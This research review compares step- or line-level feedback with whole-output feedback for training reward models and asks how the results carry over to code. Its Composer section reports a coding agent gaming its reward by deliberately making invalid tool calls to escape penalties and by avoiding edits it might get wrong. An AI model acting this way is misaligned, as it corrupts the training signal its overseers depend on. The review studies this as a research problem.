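Step labels gave better results than whole-solution labels at every dataset size, from one solution per problem to 200. Whole-solution labels from the large model also gave better results than labels from checking the final answer, which rewards solutions that reach the right answer by bad reasoning.

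This comparison is fairer than any experiment on code because the same judge supplied both forms of feedback for the same outputs. But the judge was a model, and people may flag more errors that aren't there, which damages step labels more than whole-output verdicts. Lightman and colleagues also didn't train the model that writes the solutions, so their result shows that step labels produce a better model for judging solutions, but leaves open whether they would improve the model that writes them.

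The small-scale experiments also support selecting convincing wrong answers for labelling. Training sets made up mainly of these answers were about 2.6 times as efficient as randomly selected ones. A project on code could copy this by labelling programs that the reward model rates highly but that fail their tests.

### An earlier experiment with few step labels

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, found hardly any difference in final-answer accuracy between the two kinds of feedback. They used grade-school word problems from GSM8K and asked people to mark the first step that contained a major mistake. A step qualified if it said something incorrect, or if the solver could no longer reach the right answer without undoing it (the prefix convention).

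Each reward model in the table helped to choose among 96 solutions per problem.

| Reward model trained on | Wrong final answer | Right answer, but with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Final answers, then human step labels | 14.1% | 3.5% |

Both differences could easily be due to chance. The first column is based on 1,319 test problems, but the second is based on only 200 solutions per model, and the raters often disagreed about those.

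The experiment was unlikely to show an advantage for step labels because it had so few of them. After discarding about 20% of the data, mostly from annotators who agreed poorly with others, Uesato and colleagues had step labels for 1,560 solutions. They trained the outcome model on about 680,000 solutions, 96 for each of about 7,100 problems. Because they had so little human data, they started the step model from the trained outcome model, so the second row shows the effect of adding a few step labels to many outcome labels.

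The outcome model had also learned to recognise bad steps, although it was trained only on final-answer labels. Its predictions agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time and with the final-answer labels 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a bad step in simple arithmetic is easier than working out the answer, and warn that this may not hold elsewhere.

Lightman and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the amount of feedback. In their own data, a few step labels gave similar results to many outcome labels, and step labels gave better results when the numbers were equal. They also used harder problems, where outcome labels are less informative because most attempts fail.

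Uesato and colleagues did find a large difference in reasoning. They trained one model only to reach right answers, without worked solutions to imitate, and 12.4% of its right answers contained a wrong step. One solution includes the claim that a man "goes out 6 face masks every day" but still reaches the correct total. Training the same model against an outcome-trained reward model lowered the rate to 5.5% without human step labels. They recommend outcome feedback where a reliable and complete measure of success exists, and process feedback otherwise. For code, the choice therefore depends on the quality of the tests.

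### Human and automatic step labels since 2025

Both experiments used older models, from 2022 and early 2023. Later researchers have mostly studied whether automatic labels can replace human ones. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained three versions of a 7-billion-parameter reward model. They trained the first on the human labels in PRM800K, the second on a larger language model's judgements, and the third on labels derived from completions. For the third, a step counted as correct if any of eight attempts to finish the solution from there reached the right answer, which is much like the rule Dai and colleagues used for code.

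ProcessBench tests whether a model can find the first wrong step in a solution, or detect that there is none. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of the model's accuracy on wrong solutions and its accuracy on correct ones. GSM8K is the easiest part of the benchmark, and Omni-MATH, which contains competition problems, is one of the hardest.

| Source of step labels | Training samples | ProcessBench F1, average | GSM8K part | Omni-MATH part | Best of eight solutions, accuracy |
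|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 68.2 | 44.3 | 64.9% |
| Judging model | 860,000 | 46.5 | 60.9 | 36.1 | 65.3% |
| Completions | 860,000 | 40.1 | 74.0 | 19.8 | 65.9% |

The model trained on human labels was the best at finding errors, with less than a third of the data. The model trained on completion labels did better on school problems but much worse on hard ones, where it flagged errors in 46% of the correct solutions, compared with 14% for the model trained on human labels. Completion labels for code have the same weakness.

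However, people and machines labelled different solutions, and Lightman and colleagues chose informative ones for people to label. Part of the human advantage may come from that selection. The comparison between the judging model and the completions is cleaner because both methods were used to label the same solutions.

The models rank in the opposite order in the last column. Zhang and colleagues explain that some solutions reach the right answer through a flawed step, so a reward model loses credit for penalising the flaw. The differences are about one percentage point, and none of the three models beat majority voting, which scored 66.2%. A reward model can therefore become much better at locating errors without becoming better at choosing solutions.

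Zhang and colleagues also object that completions measure the chance of eventual success, while a step label should record whether the step itself is correct. This objection matters less for code, because labels under the prefix convention record whether success is still possible.

Combining automatic methods removes some of their errors. Zhang and colleagues kept only the solutions for which the judging model and the completions agreed on where the first error was, which left about 40% of the data. Training on this subset worked about as well as training on all the judging model's labels, and much better than training on all the completion labels. *Athena* (2025) uses a similar filter, keeping a label only if a weak and a strong model's completions agree on it. It measures the accuracy of these labels against the human labels in PRM800K, so human labels are still the standard in that test,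 though they are no longer the main source of training data. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) avoids both human labels and repeated completions, and reports better results than completion labels give. Judging by Zhang and colleagues' results, however, completion labels are easy to improve on for hard problems.

### Marked errors in prose

*Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) compared marked errors in prose with rankings by the same group of annotators. A small language model answered factual questions in a paragraph, using passages supplied with each question. Annotators marked irrelevant or repetitive text, marked false or unsupported statements, and noted missing information. Wu and colleagues trained a separate reward model for each of these three kinds of error. The first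 gave a reward after every clause, the second after every sentence, and the third once for the whole answer. For comparison, annotators also ranked four answers to each question, and Wu and colleagues trained a single reward model on the rankings.

Annotators took about six minutes per question, whether they marked one answer in detail or compared four. Wu and colleagues conclude from this that detailed feedback costs no more, but marking took about four times as long per answer.

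Annotators rarely agreed on exactly where an error began and ended, but they agreed reasonably well on which clauses and sentences contained one. They agreed less when comparing whole answers. The ranking data was also harder to learn from. The reward model trained on it predicted human preferences 57.2% of the time, barely better than guessing, while the reward model for missing information reached 70.9% on its own comparisons.

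Annotators compared 200 pairs of answers from two models trained with PPO, one on marked errors and the other on rankings. They preferred the model trained on marked errors in 30.5% of cases and the one trained on rankings in 24.5%, with ties in the rest. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven almost 30% of the time. The model trained on marked errors had a clearer advantage in completeness, at 19.5% to 9.5%, but that gain can't come from locating errors, because both the annotators' judgments of completeness and the reward for it covered whole answers.

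A second experiment isolates the effect of feedback location much better. Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2 to avoid toxic language, scoring both arms with an automatic toxicity detector. One arm received a single score at the end, and the other was told after each sentence how much that sentence had lowered or raised the toxicity score. These changes add up to the final score, apart from a constant, so the arms differed only in when the reward arrived. Averaged over three runs, toxicity fell from 0.192 to 0.130 with the single score and to 0.081 with sentence rewards, which also produced more fluent text.

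Jia and colleagues' theorem supports rewarding the change in a score, and this result suggests that it is worth telling the algorithm where an error occurs even when that adds nothing to the total. However, the texts were at most 48 tokens long, and toxicity is easy to trace to a particular sentence.

Wu and colleagues also saw padding when they removed the penalty for irrelevant text. Answers became about three quarters longer because the model copied large parts of the passages to score well on completeness.

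### Error spans in translation

Researchers who evaluate machine translation have long had to choose between single scores and marked errors. In *Error Span Annotation*, Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) tested a combination of the two on English-to-German translations. Annotators first mark each error as minor or major, with a special mark for anything the translation leaves out, and then score the whole segment from 0 to 100. Kocmi and colleagues compared this method with a single score alone and with a more detailed scheme in which trained experts also classify every error.

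They measured quality by correlation with an earlier set of careful expert annotations. Two groups of annotators used the combined method.

| Method | Correlation with the expert annotations |
|---|---|
| Single score alone | 0.209 |
| Score given after marking errors | 0.227 and 0.250 |
| Score computed from the marks | 0.170 and 0.236 |
| Full error classification, repeated by other experts | 0.189 |

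Scores improved a little when annotators marked errors first. Scores calculated from the marks alone were worse than the annotators' own scores in both groups, and in one group they were also worse than scores given without any marking. Wong and Tan's fractional score also uses only the marks, so it may have the same weakness. In ranking whole translation systems, marking errors and then scoring did clearly better than scoring alone, and put 74 of 78 pairs of systems in the same order as the experts.

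Kocmi and colleagues also planted errors by replacing part of a translation with random words. Annotators gave the damaged version a lower score in 86% of cases but marked the damage in only 56%. People can evidently notice that something is wrong without recording where, which is another reason to collect an overall judgment of the output along with line labels.

The combined method took 34 seconds per segment and full classification took 49. Kocmi and colleagues had no times for single scores but assume they are much faster. Scores from the two groups using the combined method correlated at 0.48, compared with 0.28 for two groups classifying errors. There are no equivalent figures for single scores.

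The number of errors marked per segment varied widely between groups of annotators. One group marked 0.45 and the other 1.00. Under full classification, the earlier experts had marked 3.37 per segment and the new ones 0.53. Any score that counts marks will therefore depend heavily on who does the marking.

In *Correct Me If You Can*, Kreutzer, Berger and Riezler (2020) measured this problem for a score of the same form as Wong and Tan's. Ten annotators, mostly translation students, either marked wrong words or corrected the translation, and the researchers computed the proportion of words marked or changed in each sentence. Agreement between annotators on that proportion was 0.20 for markings and 0.54 for corrections, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the same person marked the same sentences again, agreement was still only 0.52. However, marking was about five times as fast as correcting,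 and training on either kind of feedback improved the translation model. A large amount of noisy marking may therefore be worth as much as a small amount of careful correction.

Annotators should disagree somewhat less about code, because it already comes divided into lines. People who mark spans in text have to decide where each error begins and ends as well as whether there is one, as *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out. Code annotators still have to decide what counts as an error. The instructions in *Prompting Large Language Models with Human Error Markings for Self-Correcting Machine Translation* (2024) address this by telling annotators to mark only words they would change or delete. Such rules usually leave no way to mark missing words, which Kreutzer and colleagues' annotators asked for. Code annotators could show that something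 is missing with a mark between two lines.

The only direct training comparison for translation uses automatic labels. In *Fine-Grained Reward Optimization for Machine Translation using Error Severity Mappings*, Ramos, Almeida and Vareta (2024) rewarded individual tokens according to the severity of errors found by a quality-estimation model. This improved translations more than one reward per sentence did, in both automatic and human evaluations, and made training more stable.

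### A negative result with images

Collins, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Thumbs Up/Down*, expected detailed feedback to help most when there were few examples. They used about 5,000 generated images, each with satisfaction ratings from nine people. One reward model predicted the average rating directly. Others first predicted up to 12 separate qualities, such as whether the image was distorted or matched the nouns in the request, and then combined them into a rating. Instead of detailed feedback helping, the direct model predicted people's ratings of new images better at every feedback budget. When people compared the images that the two kinds of model ranked highest, they showed no preference and were unsure in about half of the comparisons.

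The detailed labels came from other AI models, so poor labels may explain the failure. To test this, Collins and colleagues invented a target that depended on exactly three of the qualities. Predicting those three first worked better than predicting the target directly. Adding more qualities helped little, and using only irrelevant ones made the result much worse.

These labels describe aspects of an image rather than places in it, but for lines of code too, detail helps if it concerns what determines the overall result. A label marking an unused variable as harmless is accurate but doesn't help a trainer judge whether the program works. Detailed feedback also took longer to give. People needed 53 seconds to compare two images overall and 186 seconds in total to compare them on eight qualities one after another.

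### What limits the transfer to code

Prose and translation have no equivalent of unit tests, so detailed marks can only be compared with other human judgements there. Marks that are more useful than a human ranking may still be less useful than a test suite. Mathematics is a better guide to code because final answers are also easy to check, and step labels still worked better than final-answer checks in Lightman and colleagues' controlled comparison. But bad reasoning reaches a right final answer more easily than a wrong program passes a good test suite.

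A line of code is an instruction, and whether it is correct can also depend on later lines. By contrast, a step in a mathematical solution usually makes a claim that is already true or false when the reader reaches it, so a labeller can stop at the first false one. In code, starting a sum with `total = 1` looks like a mistake, but it is correct if the function ends with `return total - 1`. A later line can also break a correct one, for instance by changing a list that an earlier function relies on. Annotators may therefore have to read the whole program before they can judge its first line, in which case stopping at the first error means they label fewer lines but read almost as much.

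Finally, a small error does far more damage in a program than in a text. The usual formula for scoring translations subtracts 5 points for a major error and 1 for a minor one, which makes sense because readers can still use the rest of the text. Typing `<` instead of `<=` can make a program fail every test. Mathematical solutions are about as fragile, so Lightman and colleagues scored them by the probability that every step is correct rather than by the proportion of correct steps.

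## Line-level feedback from developers at work

Developers who use coding assistants judge generated code as they work, without labeling it. They accept some suggestions and ignore others, rewrite lines, comment on colleagues' changes, and complain when the assistant gets something wrong. Tool makers can collect far more of this feedback than any annotation project could pay for. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that the suggestion model in the Cursor code editor handles over 400 million requests a day. But developers are trying to finish their own work, so how they respond to a line depends on taste, timing and attention as well as correctness.

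| Feedback | What it records | Level of detail | Why it is an imperfect correctness label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review comment | A reviewer's remark on a change | One or more lines | It may be a question or a matter of style |
| Edit to generated code | What the developer changed | Lines or characters | The developer may have changed a correct line for style or a new requirement |
| Kept or deleted code | What remains after some time | Lines or characters | Wrong lines remain if nobody reads or tests them |
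| Accepted or rejected suggestion | One decision | The whole suggestion | Developers reject correct code they don't need, and accept code they mean to fix |
| Reply to an assistant | Approval or complaint | Everything the assistant did in that turn | The user may be mistaken, or may say nothing about a fault |

Suppose a developer accepts the faulty `hcf`, notices the bug, and replaces lines 4 and 5 with `a, b = b, a % b`. Her edit gives the same labels as the repair convention would for that fix. If she never tests the function, all six lines stay, so they look correct. If she accepts a correct version but renames `a` and `b` to `x` and `y`, she changes every line, and a simple comparison would mark all six as wrong.

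Review comments come closest to deliberate line labels, because reviewers attach them to particular places in the code. Many don't report a defect, though. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025), a study at Meta, considers only comments that a code change could address and leaves out questions, pointers to other code, knowledge sharing and general discussion. A line without a comment isn't necessarily correct either, since the reviewer may have skimmed it.

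### Lines that survive until the merge

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, used surviving lines to train a critic, a model that predicts whether a coding agent's work succeeded. They divided real conversations into segments, each running from a user's request to the point where the agent declares the work finished. They then traced the segment's code to a pull request, a set of changes that a developer proposes to merge into a project. Code survival is

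survival = lines still present in the final merged change / lines the segment added or modified

This has the same form as Wong and Tan's fractional score but uses survival instead of the annotators' votes. Like their score, it discards the positions of the bad lines. For comparison, Wang and colleagues used a whole-output label: whether the pull request was merged.

Of 151,837 segments, only 5,349 had a survival label and 9,750 had a merge label, partly because the researchers left a segment unlabelled when they couldn't tell which code came from it. Even so, critics trained on survival labels were consistently better at telling successful work from failures than critics trained on merge labels.

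This comes closest to comparing line-based and whole-output feedback from developers at work, but the two differ in more than their level of detail. Several conversations can contribute to one pull request, and every segment in it gets the same merge label, even if a later one overwrote its code. Survival may have worked better because it credits the right segment. A rating of each segment as a whole could also do that.

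Because they had so few outcome labels, Wang and colleagues also had a language model mark every segment for 24 features, such as insufficient testing or a frustrated user. These features supplied most of the critic's training signal, so its success at choosing among an agent's attempts is weak evidence of how well survival labels alone would work.

### Training on accepted and retained code

Cursor's Tab model predicts the developer's next edit, and the developer presses the Tab key to accept it. Jackson and colleagues train the model on these decisions. In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing 0. If the developer accepts with probability p, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

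0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Showing a suggestion therefore increases the expected reward only if p is above 25%. The actual reward also depends on the suggestion's size and on jumps to other places in the code.

The new model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher accept rate. If both figures are relative changes, developers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Training mainly removed suggestions that people didn't want, which makes the editor less distracting but is different from learning to write correct lines.

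Acceptance also depends on circumstances that have little to do with the code. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) reports that accepted suggestions tended to follow longer waits and longer gaps since the previous suggestion, and were more common in older versions of the programming environment. The difference between versions may reflect the quality of the suggestions, because a model trained on older code may suit newer versions less well.

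*Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026), by teams at Microsoft, provides the clearest evidence that a dismissed suggestion isn't necessarily wrong. When the teams stopped the editor from showing ignored suggestions again, dismissals per user fell by 22.4%, although the model was unchanged. A trainer who treated every dismissal as a "wrong" label would have measured a large improvement even though the code was no better.

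A developer's lack of response is also hard to interpret. The Microsoft teams count ignored suggestions separately from dismissed ones. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, an open-source example of this kind of training, records a rejection if the developer doesn't press Tab within ten seconds, even if they are still reading the code.

For Copilot, Microsoft also measures how many accepted characters developers have kept after 30 seconds and after five minutes. This measure excludes suggestions that people accept and immediately undo, but a bug in `hcf` could easily go unnoticed for five minutes.

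The Microsoft teams first used fixed rules to select training examples from recorded outcomes, but this alone didn't improve training because the rules included weak edits and excluded useful ones. The teams instead use a language model to grade each response, with a reward of 1 or 0 for the whole response. Developers' decisions help calibrate the grader. Over 24 rounds, an agent compared the grader's results with accepted and rejected suggestions and revised the grader's instructions. This reduced false negatives by 8.4% and false positives by 1.1%, measured on the same examples used for calibration.

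Cursor uses a more direct method for Composer, its coding agent. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe collecting users' responses to the current model, turning them into rewards, and releasing an updated model as often as every five hours. In a live comparison, the measure of edits that persist in the codebase rose by 2.28% and the measure of dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. The post gives no confidence intervals. Cursor says that part of the reward comes from the edits, but not how long an edit has to persist or whether individual lines receive separate rewards. It is reasonable to guess that Composer trains on the same two measures, but Cursor does not say so.

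Composer learned to exploit this feedback. The researchers had discarded examples in which a tool call (such as a command to read a file or run a program) was invalid, so the model learned to avoid a penalty by making a broken call on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it didn't write. Penalising only wrong lines has the same weakness.

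GitHub announced that from 24 April 2026 it would train on data from individual Copilot users unless they opted out. The data include outputs that users accept or modify, as well as users' thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. According to the announcement, training on data from Microsoft employees had already raised acceptance rates in several programming languages. The announcement doesn't explain how GitHub would train on modified outputs. GitHub could train the model to imitate the final version, which would require no line labels.

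### Approval and rejection in users' replies

*The Verification Horizon* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen team, describes the most detailed published method for learning from users' replies. The data come from senior software engineers at the company who used a coding assistant in their daily work. A language model, Qwen-Plus, reads each conversation and classifies each reply as approving of the assistant's previous work, rejecting it, or neutral. A rejection can be explicit, such as "No, revert it", or implicit, such as restating the same requirement in different words.

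The judging model must quote the user's words as evidence and label unclear cases "neutral". It also records whether the user's evaluation was fair, because an engineer may reject work that followed the instructions correctly. The dataset has 535,737 labels from 125,528 conversations. Excluding opening requests, 76.6% of the labels are neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive. Users usually move on to their next request when the work is satisfactory, so approval is much harder to detect than rejection. Errors in carrying out the work made up 56.6% of the reasons for rejection, and misunderstandings made up 21.1%.

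A label covers a whole round, which may include many edits and commands. If a user replies that `hcf` returns 0 for 12 and 8, all six lines get a negative label. Labeling each round gives more detail than labeling a long conversation once, but each label is still a whole-output rating of the code written in that round.

The Qwen team tried two ways of using the labels. The simpler one trains the model to imitate the recorded conversations but gives text from approved rounds a weight of 1.2, neutral text 1 and rejected text 0.8. The other, Span-KTO, can also make rejected text less likely. For each approved or rejected stretch S, it computes

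r(S) = sum over the tokens in S of log(π / π_ref)

where π is the probability that the model being trained gives to a token and π_ref is the original model's probability. It then compares r(S) with z, a running average over other stretches, and minimises

- −λ₁ · σ(β(r(S) − z)) for an approved stretch;
- −λ₂ · σ(−β(r(S) − z)) for a rejected one.

σ is the function written earlier as logit⁻¹, β controls how strongly the model responds, and λ₁ and λ₂ weight approval and rejection. Training raises r(S) for approved work and lowers it for rejected work. The model simply learns to imitate neutral text.

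Span-KTO did better than ordinary imitation on all five benchmarks. Its score rose from 54.2% to 59.8% on SWE-bench Verified and from 14.8% to 28.1% on an internal software engineering benchmark. The weighted version gained only one point on SWE-bench Verified. Each result comes from the method's best checkpoint (a saved version of the model), which probably exaggerates the gains somewhat. The experiment also lacks a version of Span-KTO trained on one label per conversation, so it can't show how much dividing conversations into rounds contributed.

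An experiment with the weights shows that discarding everything such broad labels reject can lower a model's score. Averaged over three versions of SWE-bench, the model scored 41.8% when rejected text had its full weight, 44.4% with a weight of 0.8, 35.1% with 0.5, and 37.2% when the researchers discarded rejected text. The Qwen team concludes that rejected rounds still contain useful material, as one would expect if a complaint about two lines also rejects the good lines around them. Line labels could separate the good lines from the bad, though nobody has tested this on the Qwen data.

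### Confirming flags proposed by a model

A model can propose faults for a person to confirm or reject one by one, so that the person doesn't have to search for them. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) presented CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to review code. CriticGPT quotes part of a program and explains what is wrong with it, which is in effect a line label with a reason.

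To train a critic model, OpenAI had contractors insert subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT and describe each one. The contractors then ranked several critiques of each altered program, and OpenAI trained the critic on these rankings with RLHF. Knowing about a specific bug made the ranking easier, and contractors agreed less about critiques of unaltered programs.

CriticGPT caught more inserted bugs than contractors who had a median of five years' Python experience and spent around 50 minutes on each critique. For errors that ChatGPT had made itself, people preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. But CriticGPT also reported far more imaginary bugs and trivial problems than people did. Contractors who started from its comments wrote more comprehensive critiques than contractors working alone, and made fewer false claims than CriticGPT alone.

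The critic also helped people find faults that others had missed. McAleese and colleagues ran the critic on ChatGPT answers, mostly not about code, that a contractor had rated flawless. People then re-examined the answers in which the critic reported a problem, and in 24% of them found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, a second contractor gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of answers first rated flawless. The difference overstates how much critiques improve a person's judgement, because the critic also selected which answers to check.

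OpenAI's later reviewer can read the whole project and run code. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that pull request authors at OpenAI changed their code in response to 52.7% of its comments. For pull requests written entirely by OpenAI's Codex agent, the figure was 46%. By October 2025 the reviewer was handling over 100,000 external pull requests a day, and more than 80% of reactions to its comments were positive.

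A code change is some evidence that a flag was right, but authors also make harmless changes to satisfy a reviewer. They often had Codex make the change, so some may have accepted a flag with little checking. The 47.3% of comments that led to no change can't all count as false flags, because an author may agree with a comment but consider it unimportant.

Trębacz and colleagues choose what to show by weighing the benefit of a correct comment against the cost of checking it and the damage from a false alarm. Suppose a correct comment saves an hour, checking any comment takes five minutes, and a false alarm wastes another ten. A comment with probability P of being correct is worth showing if

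60P − 5 − 10(1 − P) > 0

or P is above 21%. They accept some missed bugs in the deployed reviewer to avoid annoying developers, but prefer a more sensitive checker for training. A project that collects labels has a reason to lean towards sensitivity too, because annotators may never look at a line that the model didn't flag.

*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) found, in an experiment with 29 professional developers, that those who received an automatic review concentrated on the places it flagged and searched less for problems elsewhere. They considered most of the issues it raised valid, but they didn't finish sooner or feel more confident.

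Other evidence of time savings is similarly modest. Google gave about half its developers a tool that comments on coding practices, and *AI-Assisted Assessment of Coding Practices in Modern Code Review* (2024) reports no significant change in the time they spent on reviews. In *Automated Code Review Using Large Language Models at Ericsson* (2025), four of nine developers said that a review tool saved them time. All these tools predate the current generation of models. But developers still have to understand the program to check a flag properly, so even a better model may save less time than expected.

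A calculation with assumed rates shows how an annotator's trust in a model's flags changes the labels. Suppose 500 of 10,000 lines are wrong, and a model flags 70% of the wrong lines and 5% of the correct ones. An annotator working alone flags 40% of the wrong lines and 1% of the correct ones. When checking the model's flags, the annotator confirms 90% of the true flags and 20% of the false ones.

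| How the annotator works | Wrong lines found | Correct lines marked wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 200 | 95 |
| Checks the flags, then reads the other lines as before | 375 | 185 |
| Checks only the flags | 315 | 95 |
| Accepts every flag | 350 | 475 |

Annotators who check only the model's flags find many more errors than those working alone, with no more false flags. But they all miss the 150 errors that the model missed, so adding annotators doesn't help find them. If the generator and the reviewing model come from the same family, these may be the same errors the generator makes most often. A project can measure how many errors are missed this way by having some annotators label programs before they see the model's flags, and by including known errors that the model misses among its honeypots.

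### Votes between two programs

Developers can also compare two programs and vote for the better one. The vote is a rating of the whole output and doesn't show whether either program works, but people don't need to agree on a scale. McAleese and colleagues found that people's ratings were more consistent when they compared critiques of the same program than when they compared critiques of different programs.

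Votes suit web pages and other programs whose quality is partly visual, because line labels would miss much of that quality. But appearance can mislead voters. In *The Verification Horizon*, human evaluators tended to prefer impressive-looking pages that didn't work properly, and a detailed checklist reduced this tendency.

In the same work, automatic judges ranked eight models much as people did, with rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.91, but agreed with the result of only 34–41% of 15,698 individual comparisons. Ties probably explain part of the low agreement, since guessing between two options would give about 50%. Many votes can evidently produce a reliable ranking of models even when a single vote is a poor label for a single program.

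Current practice appears to rely mainly on feedback about units larger than a line, such as suggestions, whole responses and rounds of conversation. None of the accounts above describes rewarding the lines a developer kept and penalising the ones she changed, although editors can record both. Companies may do this without publishing it.
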